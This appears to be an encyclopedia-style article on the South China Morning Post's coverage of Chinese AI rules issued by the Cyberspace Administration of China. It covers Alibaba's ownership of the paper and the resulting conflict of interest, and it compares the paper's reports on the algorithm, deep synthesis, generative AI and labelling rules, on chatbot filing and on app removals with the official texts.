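# South China Morning Post reporting on Chinese AI regulation and the Cyberspace Administration of China

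## The newspaper, its owner and the regulator

The South China Morning Post (SCMP) is an English-language daily based in Hong Kong. It has reported on mainland China's rules for artificial intelligence since the first drafts appeared in 2021, and foreign media and scholars often cite its reports. Most of the rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. They cover recommendation algorithms, AI-generated text, images and sound, public chatbots, and the labels that AI-made content must carry. Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that owns the SCMP, must follow these rules.

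The campaigner Tse Tsan-tai and the British journalist Alfred Cunningham founded the paper in 1903. According to the South China Morning Post's *Our Company*, Rupert Murdoch's News Corp later bought it, and in 1993 the Kerry Group of the Malaysian businessman Robert Kuok became its largest shareholder. The publisher now has more than 650 staff, most of them in Hong Kong, with teams in mainland China, Singapore and the United States. The South China Morning Post's *Corporate Overview* also gives a global reach of 35 million and readers in 190 countries. These are the company's own figures, and "reach" can include both subscribers and people who followed a single link. Mainland censors block the website, so people in mainland China, where the AI rules apply, can't easily read the coverage.

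The technology desk, which has its own policy section, covers AI rules, as do the China politics desk and the opinion pages. The news desks' subjects overlap. For example, the story on President Xi Jinping's July 2026 warning against creating new "historical injustices" in the AI era ran under technology policy.

### Who owns the paper

Alibaba agreed in December 2015 to buy the SCMP and its sister media businesses for US$266 million, as the Malaysian newspaper The Star (2015) reported. The seller, SCMP Group, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that traditional publishing faced an "uncertain" future. The deal closed on 5 April 2016.

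Alibaba still owned the South China Morning Post in 2026. An April article in the paper about a new technology committee at Alibaba includes the disclosure "Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post". The paper's topic page on Alibaba's AI app, the South China Morning Post's *Qwen*, carried the same disclosure in June. In March 2021 news outlets reported that Beijing was pressing Alibaba to give up its media holdings, and that November the SCMP's chief executive, Gary Liu, told staff that no sale was in the works. Alibaba does dispose of businesses, and *Alibaba's $2 billion gaming exit signals where Beijing wants its money* (Osmonbekov, 2026) covered one such disposal in August, but no report of a buyer for the newspaper has surfaced.

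In October 2025, Tammy Tam, the paper's editor-in-chief since 2016, became publisher, which put the editorial and business operations under one person. Chow Chung-yan took over as editor-in-chief.

### The conflict of interest

Alibaba runs shopping platforms whose recommendation algorithms fall under CAC rules, and it builds the Qwen family of AI models. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max, which it said outscored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the Chinese rival Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, according to a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Companies must register a chatbot with the CAC before offering it to the mainland public. This process is officially called "filing", but in practice it works as approval before launch.

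The regulator's decisions about other companies' products can also affect Alibaba. Apple's Siri for the Chinese market, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Headlines from November 2026 in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Alibaba* show Apple testing that version of Siri and completing the filings for its AI service on tablets and laptops, after winning approval for phones.

It isn't obvious which way all this would bias the coverage. An owner that depends on the CAC's goodwill might prefer gentle stories about the regulator. It would also gain from lighter rules, so it has reason to welcome stories about how burdensome the present ones are. The owner also competes with other companies that the SCMP covers. The Qwen topic page has carried a story suggesting that ByteDance's attempt to charge for its chatbot Doubao, a competitor of Qwen, may have backfired. That story may be fair, but an outsider can't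 tell whether the paper would have pursued the same story about Qwen as hard.

Disclosure and careful attribution deal with part of this problem. In July 2026 the SCMP reporter Coco Feng (2026) attributed the ranking in *Alibaba previews Qwen3.8, claiming its strength trails only Anthropic's Fable 5* to Alibaba's own post on X. Readers can see that the claim is Alibaba's, but they need another source to find out whether it is true.

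Technology companies also help write the rules. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Sheehan (2024) traced the origins of the first two sets of rules and found that Chinese companies had nudged regulators towards the blander term "deep synthesis" instead of "deepfakes". Policy researchers at the big platforms helped shape the rules, as did mid-level officials, academics and journalists. So when the SCMP reports on a draft, its owner may have commercial and lobbying interests in the wording.

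### Criticism of the paper's independence

Doubts about the SCMP predate Alibaba's purchase. The China Story's *Alibaba Buys the South China Morning Post* counts ten chief editors in the eleven years after 2000. In 2012 the editor-in-chief, Wang Xiangwei, cut the paper's first report on the death of the dissident Li Wangyang to two paragraphs. He later admitted this was a bad decision.

Critics of the paper's new owner, Alibaba, start from what its executives said they wanted. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, told the editorial staff that most of what outsiders understood about China was wrong, according to a report carried by the US public broadcaster WUWF (2016). The same report said that the paper's mainland coverage had gradually softened in recent years, and that the paper had shut down a Chinese-language website and deleted its archives. *A Hong Kong Newspaper on a Mission to Promote China's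 Soft Power*, a New York Times article by Hernández (2018), reported that readership was surging and that the newsroom had dozens of new journalists. Hernández wrote that Alibaba had paid for the revival and had also given the paper the job of improving China's image.

Critics also point to particular decisions:

- In 2017 the SCMP withdrew a column that hinted at business ties in a senior leader's family, citing "multiple unverifiable insinuations". The columnist resigned.
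- In 2018 it published an interview with the bookseller Gui Minhai while he was in Chinese detention. Magnus Fiskesjö, a Cornell academic and friend of Gui, said that the paper could no longer be trusted as independent.
- In 2022 a former senior editor, Peter Langan, said he had resigned because the paper rejected his three-month investigation into abuses in Xinjiang. The SCMP replied that the work had failed its verification process and publishing standards.

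In June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong that punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. The pro-democracy newspaper Apple Daily closed a year later, after police arrested its executives. An article explaining how to label AI-generated video bears little resemblance to any of these offences. The law is more likely to affect AI coverage by discouraging sources, since a lawyer or academic in Hong Kong or on the mainland may not want to criticise a Chinese regulator by name. This effect is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

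The paper and its owner reject the general charge. At the time of the purchase, Joseph Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, promised that the SCMP would remain "objective, accurate and fair", in a statement quoted by The China Story. He argued that fears about the new owner were themselves biased and that the world needed more than one view of China. The company also says the SCMP has been Hong Kong's most trusted newspaper for 25 years. Chinese University of Hong Kong surveys cited in *From "them" to "us"?* (Yu and Feng, 2025) are slightly less favourable, ranking the paper first for credibility from 2006 to 2016 and second after that.

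The disputed decisions involve dissidents, Xinjiang and the families of leaders, and none concerns AI rules. Publishing on those subjects carries much more political risk than reporting a rule that the CAC itself has announced and wants people to know about. It would be a mistake to assume that the paper is equally cautious about AI rules, or that it exercises no caution there at all.

### What content studies have measured

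Yu and Feng offer the most systematic evidence on how the paper's China coverage has changed. They compared news reports from July 1997 to June 2000 with reports from July 2015 to June 2018. They took reports from the main news section for the first ten days of each month, leaving out opinion pieces and any report that mentioned Hong Kong, which gave them 757 reports for the earlier period and 1,246 for the later one. They then used software to find the words that were unusually frequent in each set, compared with a million-word sample of ordinary British English, and sorted the top 200 by theme.

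| Theme | Keywords, 1997–2000 | Keywords, 2015–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic politics | 76 | 42 |
| Human rights | 38 | 4 |
| Diplomatic disputes | 22 | 44 |
| Global or regional power | 2 | 38 |

They conclude that the picture of China changed from a very negative one centred on human rights to a largely positive one centred on its economic and global power, though they found some ambivalence in the later reports.

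The shift is large, but it is weak evidence of Alibaba's influence. The two periods are fifteen years apart, and China's place in the world changed enormously in between, so any newspaper would have written more about its global power. The study includes no second newspaper for comparison, and its later sample begins nine months before Alibaba took over.

A narrower 2018 study by Wiebrecht bears more directly on the owner's influence. As Yu and Feng summarise it, Wiebrecht analysed the paper's coverage of Hong Kong independence from 2015 to 2017 and found an increasingly pro-China position. Reporters quoted mainland and Hong Kong officials more often and hardly gave independence activists a voice. This finding is more relevant to AI coverage than the keyword counts are, because a slant could most easily enter a story about regulation through the choice of whom to quote. However, AI labelling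 is a less sensitive subject than independence, which is about as sensitive as a subject gets in Hong Kong. There appears to be no content study of the SCMP's reporting on AI rules.

### The regulator and the rank of its rules

The CAC belongs to both the Communist Party and the state. It doubles as the office of a party commission on cyberspace that Xi chairs, though Sheehan finds no sign that Xi takes part in writing particular AI rules. Its original concern is online content, and its first choices of what to regulate reflect that. Sheehan traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to the party's alarm at Toutiao, a news app that used an algorithm instead of an editor to decide which stories people saw.

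The CAC published the drafts of both early sets of rules alone, but other ministries signed the final texts with it. The industry and public security ministries signed both, and the market regulator also signed the algorithm rules, which also cover unfair pricing and competition. A story that credits a new rule to the CAC is therefore usually right about who led the work, but other agencies may share the power to enforce it.

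Chinese legal texts are strictly ranked. Laws come from the National People's Congress, the legislature, or its Standing Committee. Below them are the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, and then the departmental rules of ministries and agencies such as the CAC. Courts must apply laws but only refer to departmental rules. A departmental rule can by itself create only mild penalties, such as warnings and limited fines. Heavier penalties require a basis in a law or a State Council regulation.

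Technical standards are separate from rules and specify how to do what a rule demands, for example where in a file's metadata an AI label should go. Companies must follow mandatory national standards, but recommended ones are formally optional. English-language writers often blur these categories. Sheehan, for example, calls the CAC's rules "regulations", a word that in a strict translation applies only to the State Council's texts.

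All five sets of AI rules in the table below come from agencies and rank below laws. The "deep synthesis" rules cover AI-generated or AI-altered media, the Generative AI Measures cover services such as chatbots, and the Labelling Measures cover marks on AI-made content. Sheehan gives the dates for the first two.

| Rules | Draft | Final text signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
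| Deep synthesis rules | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI Measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |
| Labelling Measures | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 1 September 2025 |
| Rules on human-like AI services | 27 December 2025 | 2026 | 2026 |

The CAC often publishes a text some days after signing it. The Generative AI Measures are dated 10 July 2023, but the CAC published them on 13 July, so two accurate reports can give different dates for the same rule.

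The newest rules cover AI that imitates a human personality and engages users emotionally, such as companion chatbots. The December 2025 draft would require providers to tell users they are talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and step in when someone shows signs of dependence.

SCMP stories about these rules use different kinds of evidence. Some describe a text that the CAC has published, and these can show what a rule requires because anyone can check them against the original. Others describe what companies did in particular cases, such as registering a model, pulling an app or adding labels. Stories that rely on experts and officials can show what informed people expected or wanted at the time.

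## Reports on the published rules, checked against the official texts

The first four sets of AI rules all exist in English translation, so even readers without Chinese can compare the SCMP's reports with them.

### Algorithm recommendation rules

The South China Morning Post published *China's algorithm law takes effect to curb Big Tech's sway* on 1 March 2022, the day the rules on recommendation algorithms took effect. The headline and opening were mainly about public opinion. The rules required companies to "promote positive energy", a party phrase for uplifting content that fits official values, and to let users decline personalised recommendations. The story also mentioned that Weibo, Douyin and WeChat had just closed thousands of accounts over provocative posts about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

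The official text supports all of this (English version in Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Translation*). Article 6 contains the phrase about positive energy. Article 11 requires platforms to fill prominent places, such as front pages and trending searches, with content that fits mainstream values. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate trending topics or use algorithms to sway online opinion. Article 17 contains the opt-out, which requires companies to offer either recommendations that ignore the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off. It also lets users delete the tags that an algorithm uses to target them.

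But much of the text has little to do with public opinion:

- **Minors (Article 18).** Platforms may not show children content that could lead them to copy dangerous behaviour, or use recommendations to get them hooked.
- **Older people (Article 19).** Services must suit older users' needs, such as travel and medical care, and watch for fraud against them.
- **Workers (Article 20).** Companies that assign jobs by algorithm, as food delivery platforms do, must protect workers' pay and rest. This applies to how the algorithm allocates orders and sets pay, hours and rewards.
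- **Prices (Article 21).** Sellers may not use a customer's habits to charge that customer an unreasonably different price.

*China increases Big Tech algorithm control*, in China Economic Review, quoted Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who linked the rules to worries about ageing, corporate transparency and competition as well as online content.

The SCMP had good reason to lead with public opinion, because the CAC did the same. The day before the rules took effect, the CAC issued a notice about companies whose services can influence opinion, according to TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022). Article 24 requires these companies to file their algorithms within ten working days of starting a service.

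Article 31 sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for companies that manipulate trending topics, deny users the opt-out or fail to file, if the case is serious or they refuse to correct the problem. The rules set no such fine for breaking the articles on minors, older people, workers or prices, which Article 32 leaves to other applicable laws and rules. The article on "positive energy", the phrase in the SCMP's subheading, has no fine of its own either, so it is among the harder parts of the rules to enforce directly.

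Strictly speaking, the word "law" in the headline is wrong. China Justice Observer's *Regulations on the Administration of Algorithm Recommendation of Internet Information Services* (2022) classes the text as a departmental rule, and the SCMP story itself used "regulation" and "rules". Fortune (2021) had already made the same error, calling the draft an "algorithm law".

A reader who thinks these rules are a law will probably overestimate the penalties, since the top fine was worth about US$16,000, which is negligible for a company like Alibaba. Under Article 2, the rules also give way wherever a law or a State Council regulation provides otherwise. Calling them an "algorithm law" makes it hard to follow the long discussion about whether China should pass a national AI law. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* avoided this problem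 by calling a later set of rules "a binding national regulation, not a law".

### Deep synthesis rules

The South China Morning Post covered the next set of rules at the draft stage. Its January 2022 story, *China targets deepfakes in proposed regulation governing deep learning AI technologies*, listed the main duties for companies that offer face-swapping and similar tools. They would have to verify users' identities, label altered files, set up a complaint system and follow "the correct political direction". App stores would have to remove services when ordered to. The story also disclosed that the paper belonged to Alibaba, one of 11 companies that regulators had summoned over deepfakes the previous March.

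Most of these duties remained in the final text, the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Identity checks are in Article 9, complaints in Article 12 and app stores in Article 13. In its January story, the SCMP reported a fine of up to 100,000 yuan for first offenders and warned that the final version could change. The final Article 22 contains no amount and refers to penalties in existing laws and regulations.

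The SCMP reported on the final rules in December 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on the In-depth Synthesis Management of Internet Information Services* (2022) shows that the CAC published them on the evening of 11 December. IAPP's *New Chinese deep synthesis rules attempt to stamp out deep fakes* (2022), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, summarised the SCMP report. According to that summary, companies must label "doctored content" and obtain consent before editing a person's image or voice.

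The reporting on consent is not quite right. If someone wants to put a colleague's face into a film clip, Article 14 requires the app to prompt that user to tell the colleague and get the colleague's separate consent. The app doesn't have to contact the colleague itself, so in practice its duty may only be to show a message on a screen. That protects the colleague much less than a rule requiring the company to collect the consent.

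It is unclear who introduced this simplification. Quartz also wrote that companies had to get the consent. Tech Wire Asia's *China to rein in deepfake tech starting next month* (2022), which drew on the same SCMP report, did not say who had to get it. The problem is clearer in the SCMP's January story, which described the draft as requiring "user consent". Under the final text, the person in the picture must consent, and that person may never have used the app.

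"Doctored content" is also narrower than the rules, which cover material that AI makes from scratch. Article 16 requires companies to add a technical mark that doesn't interfere with use to everything their tools produce or edit. Article 17 also requires a conspicuous label where the public might be misled, and it first lists services that hold conversations or write text like a person. The agencies signed the rules on 25 November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

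Tech Wire Asia also credits the SCMP with reporting that companies can only repost news made with this technology if it comes from a government list of 1,358 approved outlets. Article 6 requires reposts to follow the existing law on news sources but doesn't include the number. The SCMP evidently added the figure from outside the rules, and it helps show how tight the restriction is.

### Generative AI Measures

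The CAC released its draft rules for chatbots and other generative AI on 11 April 2023. According to the South China Morning Post's *China's internet watchdog proposes rules, security assessment for AI tools*, companies would have to prevent discriminatory and false content, uphold socialist values and pass a CAC security assessment before serving the public. Except for the word "pass", this matches Articles 4 and 6 of the draft, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Translation*. Article 6 required companies to submit an assessment to the CAC, without explicitly stating that the CAC could reject it. Still, "pass" turned out to be a fair description of how the system works.

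The SCMP reported both the draft's demand for socialist values, which dates back to the 2016 cybersecurity law, and its security reviews. Princeton CITP's *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations* found that The Wall Street Journal had concentrated on the values requirement and Bloomberg on the reviews. The SCMP also quoted Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, who thought the draft wouldn't burden companies much because they already knew its content requirements.

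Zhang was right about the content requirements, but other parts of the draft were new and very demanding. It required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate and that everything their models generated was true. Language models produce likely text, and nobody knew how to guarantee that it would be true, so the draft, taken literally, would have outlawed every chatbot then in existence.

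The final text, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), dropped or weakened these demands, along with several others:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public (Art. 2) | Only services to the mainland public; research and internal use are exempt (Art. 2) |
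| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (Art. 7) | Companies must take "effective measures" to improve these qualities (Art. 7) |
| Output | Must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Companies must take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable (Art. 4) |
| Banned output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Stop and remove it, correct the model and report to regulators; no deadline (Art. 14) |
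| Security assessment | Every service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users (Art. 10) | Protect minors (Art. 10) |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and suspension; no fine (Art. 21) |
| Support for development | One article backing home-grown technology and international cooperation (Art. 3) | Equal weight for development and security; shared computing power and public training data (Arts. 3, 5 and 6) |

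Pan noted the change of direction in the SCMP's news report on the final text, *China sets out new rules for generative AI*, writing that the new version had "a more supportive tone" than the draft. Pan cited the authorities' promise to encourage innovation, which is in Article 3, and the absence of fines. On the same day, Ye (2023) reported for Reuters, in *China says generative AI rules to apply only to products*, that Beijing had softened its tone. Jeremy Daum, who runs the China Law Translate website, went further in Dawn's *China's new rules on AI-generated content*, saying that many of the strictest controls now gave way to the promotion of innovation.

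The claim is accurate, and if anything "tone" understates the change. The research exemption and the switch from guaranteeing accuracy to improving it changed what companies had to do. A laboratory could now train a model and test it in-house without falling under the Measures.

The CAC's removal of the fines is weaker evidence. The draft's fine was small and applied only where no law or State Council regulation already set a penalty. Under the final Article 21, regulators still first apply the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, so a company that leaks its users' conversations faces the same penalties under the data laws as it would have under the draft.

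The law firm Cooley's *China Issues Measures on Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) lists the duty to authenticate users' real identities among those removed from the final version of the generative AI measures. But the deep synthesis rules, which were already in force, require identity checks for services that generate text, images or sound, so most chatbot companies still had to verify users' identities.

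The final text softened parts of the draft but kept the ban on content that incites subversion or separatism, and companies are still responsible for what their models produce. It also added Article 20, which lets the CAC have other bodies use technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. Pan's opening paragraph gave these controls appropriate weight by leading with "core socialist values" and Beijing's wish to control the roll-out of chatbots.

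Pan's report agrees with the official record on the basic facts. The Library of Congress's *China* (2023) also lists seven agencies, the CAC and six others. However, Pan wrote that the six were involved in "the draft rules", although the CAC had released the April draft alone. The Chinese text can't confirm his description of the Measures as the world's earliest and most detailed, because that is a judgement about how they compare with other countries' rules.

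Public comments on the draft closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved the Measures at a meeting on 23 May, according to the order printed with the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). If the approved version was close to the one published in July, officials either rewrote the draft in about two weeks or started before the comment period ended.

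### Labelling Measures

The deep synthesis rules already required labels but left companies to work out what a label should look like. The Labelling Measures of March 2025 and a technical standard, GB 45438-2025, fill this gap. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, by ocpl, calls GB 45438-2025 the country's first mandatory national standard on AI.

An example shows how they fit together. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* reports that in January 2025, after an earthquake in Tibet, an AI-generated picture of a child under rubble spread widely online. Suppose someone now uses a Chinese app to make a video of the same scene.

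The app must first add an explicit label, which viewers can see. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require a conspicuous notice on the opening screen (Article 4). Under the standard, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, the notice must appear at the edge or in a corner of the frame for at least two seconds and contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "generated" or "synthesised". The text's height must be at least 5% of the frame's shortest side, so a phone video 1,080 pixels wide needs characters at least 54 pixels high.

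The app must also add an implicit label to the file's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file (Article 5). The label goes in a field marked "AIGC" and records that the content is AI-generated, which company's tool made it, and a reference number for the video.

The user then uploads the video to a social media platform, and has a duty to declare that AI made it (Article 10). The platform must check the file and add a notice next to the post. The wording depends on what the platform finds (Article 6):

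| What the platform finds | Notice to viewers | Value in the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| A metadata label that identifies the video as AI-generated | The video is AI-generated | 1 |
| No metadata label, but the user declares it | The video may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No metadata label and no declaration, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The video is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In the middle case, the user admits to using AI but gets only a "may be", presumably because the platform has no evidence beyond the user's word. In all three cases, the platform also writes its own name or code and a reference number into the file so that investigators can later trace how the video spread.

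The system has a gap when a user strips out the metadata, crops the visible label and declares nothing, because the platform must then detect AI video by other means. Article 10 forbids malicious removal of labels, but this does little if nobody notices the removal. An unnamed lawyer cited by Geopolitechs doubted whether platforms, users and regulators had reliable tools for detecting such videos.

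The SCMP reported on the Measures in March 2025. Wong's *China mandates labels for all AI-generated content in fresh push against fraud* correctly gave the four issuing agencies, the start date of 1 September and the two kinds of label. It also cited a Center for Data Innovation study of labelling mandates, according to ITIF's *China Mandates Labels for All AI-Generated Content in Fresh Push Against Fraud* (2025).

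Three details differ from the official text:

- The headline's "all AI-generated content" is accurate for the metadata label. The visible label is compulsory only for the services listed in Article 17 of the deep synthesis rules, as Bird & Bird's *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China* explains. The list ends with a broad catch-all, so the gap is small. A bigger exception is Article 9, which lets a user ask for a copy without the visible label. The company must first make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record for at least six months.
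- Wong wrote that implicit labels "such as digital watermarks" should go in the metadata. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the picture or sound itself. The Measures require the metadata label and only encourage watermarks. This matters for the earthquake video, because a screen recording would lose the original metadata but might preserve a watermark.
- Wong reported that app stores must assess AI-related features. Article 7 asks for less: a store must find out whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check the app's labelling materials.

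Wong called the Labelling Measures a "directive", which is a better term than "law". The agencies issued the three earlier sets of rules by numbered order, the usual form for a departmental rule, but sent out the Measures with a circular to their local offices, so the Measures may formally rank even lower than the other three. They set no fines, and Article 13 leaves penalties to existing laws and rules.

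### What the texts leave open

These reports are reliable on dates, issuing agencies and main duties. They sometimes misstate exactly who must do what or how widely a rule applies, so readers who need those details will need the official texts.

Neither the reports nor the texts can show how the CAC applies a rule. Under Article 25 of the algorithm rules, for example, officials must accept a complete filing within 30 working days and issue a number. Filing for public chatbots works quite differently from the simple registry this suggests.

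## Reports on what companies and platforms did: registration, approvals, removals and labels

### How filing works

A company can register a recommendation algorithm after launching it, but must register a chatbot before opening it to the public, and must first show that the model passes a set of safety tests.

The duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any chatbot open to the public. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, note that the deep synthesis rules also require the company that supplies the underlying technology to file its algorithm. For a new chatbot, the process runs roughly like this:

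1. The company tests its training data and model and writes a security assessment.
2. It applies to the local office of the CAC, which reviews the application before it goes to Beijing.
3. The national CAC completes the filing and adds the service to a public list.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number in the app or on its product page.

The local office uses a shorter process to register an app that only calls a model another company has already filed. So when a company announces that its AI product is "registered", it may have put its own model through the national process, or its product may only call another company's model.

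The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The English version is CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), by a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion, separatism, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable medical information, and sets these pass marks:

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
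|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

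The third test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether. A model may refuse only 15 of 300 questions that it should answer, which include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs".

The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output. The company must also screen what users type, for example with a keyword list, which the standard suggests should have at least 10,000 terms and be updated weekly. A finished chatbot may therefore block far more than its test score indicates.

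The "T" in the standard's name marks it as recommended, and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry. But according to the standard's introduction, it supports filing, so a company that wants a filing number has a strong reason to follow it. Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps and features, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at the end of 2025 at 748 and 435. Beijing city officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*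 (2026).

Judging by these figures, filing seems to have become routine. However, the figures include only companies that succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how many the CAC rejected or how many gave up.

### The 2022 list of algorithms

The CAC published its first list of filed algorithms on 12 August 2022. It covered 30 algorithms in apps such as Alibaba's Taobao, Tencent's WeChat, Meituan and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Each entry had a classification number and a brief description of what the algorithm was for, according to *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022), a Reuters story in The Star.

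The list contained no computer code, according to McGregor (2022) in Fortune's *China’s Big Tech built some of the world’s most powerful algorithms*. Some coverage made it sound like a leak of trade secrets, including the article's own headline, which said that Beijing had "exposed some closely-guarded details online". Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China called it "a big question mark" whether companies had given the CAC any code privately. *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), a Bloomberg story published by Caixin, noted that the CAC was asking only for basic information at that stage.

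The Internet Governance Project's *Regulation of algorithmic regulation begins* (2022) found that the public descriptions differed little from what Facebook and YouTube already published about their own systems. The bigger change was that the CAC held more detailed data than it released and had the power to intervene.

The list is good evidence that these companies had filed something, but it gives little information about how their algorithms behaved. A delivery rider might learn from a short description that an algorithm assigns orders, but not whether it allows enough time to complete them, which is what the rules on workers are about.

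It is unclear whether the SCMP ran a report of its own on the list, which included its owner's algorithms.

### Apple's removals

On Tuesday 1 August 2023, two weeks before the Generative AI Measures took effect, more than a hundred apps offering ChatGPT-like services disappeared from Apple's app store in China. The SCMP's report, by Shen, in *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*, used several kinds of evidence:

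- **App-store data.** Qimai, a Chinese company that tracks app stores, recorded the removals. They included ChatGAi Plus, which had ranked ninth among paid apps until it vanished that afternoon.
- **Apple's notice to developers.** Zhenlu Zuo, a developer of the removed app OpenCat, posted a screenshot of it on X. Apple wrote that the apps contained content that is illegal in China. It urged developers to follow the deep synthesis rules and obtain a licence from the industry ministry.
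- **A company statement.** The chatbot Spark returned on Wednesday morning, after its maker iFlytek said that the app had gone through an update.

This is strong evidence that the removals happened, because Qimai had no stake in Apple's decision and anyone with a Chinese App Store account could have searched for the missing apps.

The reason for the removals is less certain. The SCMP's headline linked them to the rules that were about to take effect, and Apple's notice mentioned tighter regulation of generative AI, but the rules Apple told developers to follow had been in force since January. A single screenshot also can't show that every developer received the same explanation.

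TechNode used the same Qimai data and screenshot, and quoted Apple as acting "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government". It also cited a report by China Star Market, whose unnamed source close to regulators said the apps fell short in how they collected and used data, and expected them to stay out of the store for a long time. Spark, however, was back within about 12 hours. Baidu's Ernie Bot stayed in the store throughout, although only people with an invitation code could use the chatbot.

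9to5Mac, a US site about Apple, quoted the SCMP at length and added no evidence of its own about the removals. It also repeated the SCMP's description of China's generative AI rules as the world's earliest and most detailed. Most of the story on all three sites came from one data company and one developer's post, but someone who saw all three versions could easily think that three newsrooms had confirmed it separately.

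### The first chatbot approvals

The first companies to complete the new process opened their chatbots to the public on 31 August 2023. Jiang's SCMP report, *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public*, named four. KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*, translated from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, listed eight. Dong's TechNode report listed the same eight and added three companies that were preparing to launch, but didn't describe those three as approved.

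| Number | Organisations | What they had in common |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Baidu, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, Baichuan | Each had announced that its chatbot was open to everyone |
| 8 | Those four, plus ByteDance, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and Shanghai AI Laboratory | All had approval and were based in Beijing or Shanghai |
| 11 | Those eight, plus Huawei, Tencent and iFlytek | Beijing News reported that the extra three were preparing to launch |

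The reports don't really conflict, because Jiang worked from separate statements that the four companies issued early Thursday morning, and the story called the approvals a "first batch" without saying that only those four were in it. Eight is the best figure for approvals in that first announcement.

Reporters in 2023 had to rely on companies and leaks to learn which chatbots had completed filing, because the CAC began publishing its list of filed services only in April 2024. Alibaba wasn't among the eight, for example, but Dong, again citing China Star Market, reported a claim by someone in Alibaba's cloud unit that the company's chatbot had also completed filing and was ready for release.

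Baidu's case shows that a reader could easily mistake one kind of filing for another. According to KrASIA, Ernie Bot was on a list of 41 deep synthesis algorithms that the CAC released on 20 June 2023. Baidu could have truthfully announced in June that the regulator had registered Ernie Bot's algorithm, but ordinary users had to wait another ten weeks for the chatbot.

### Labels on social media

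When the Labelling Measures took effect on 1 September 2025, the SCMP described how WeChat, Douyin, Weibo and RedNote were responding, relying largely on what the platforms had just posted. WeChat told creators to declare AI-generated content. Douyin encouraged them to add visible labels and said it also used metadata to detect where content came from. Weibo gave users a way to report unlabelled posts, and RedNote reserved the right to add labels that users had left out.

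Douyin's wording was softer than the rule, which requires users to declare AI content. In 2023, the South China Morning Post's *TikTok’s Chinese sibling Douyin asks creators on the platform to label content* had already reported that the app was introducing labelling requirements for creators under the deep synthesis rules.

Other outlets repeated the platforms' statements in firmer terms. Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material* credited the SCMP and said that users "are now seeing such labels on posts". The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese social media firms comply with strict AI labelling law* went further, although the article mostly described messages platforms had sent their users. Neither article mentioned checking any posts.

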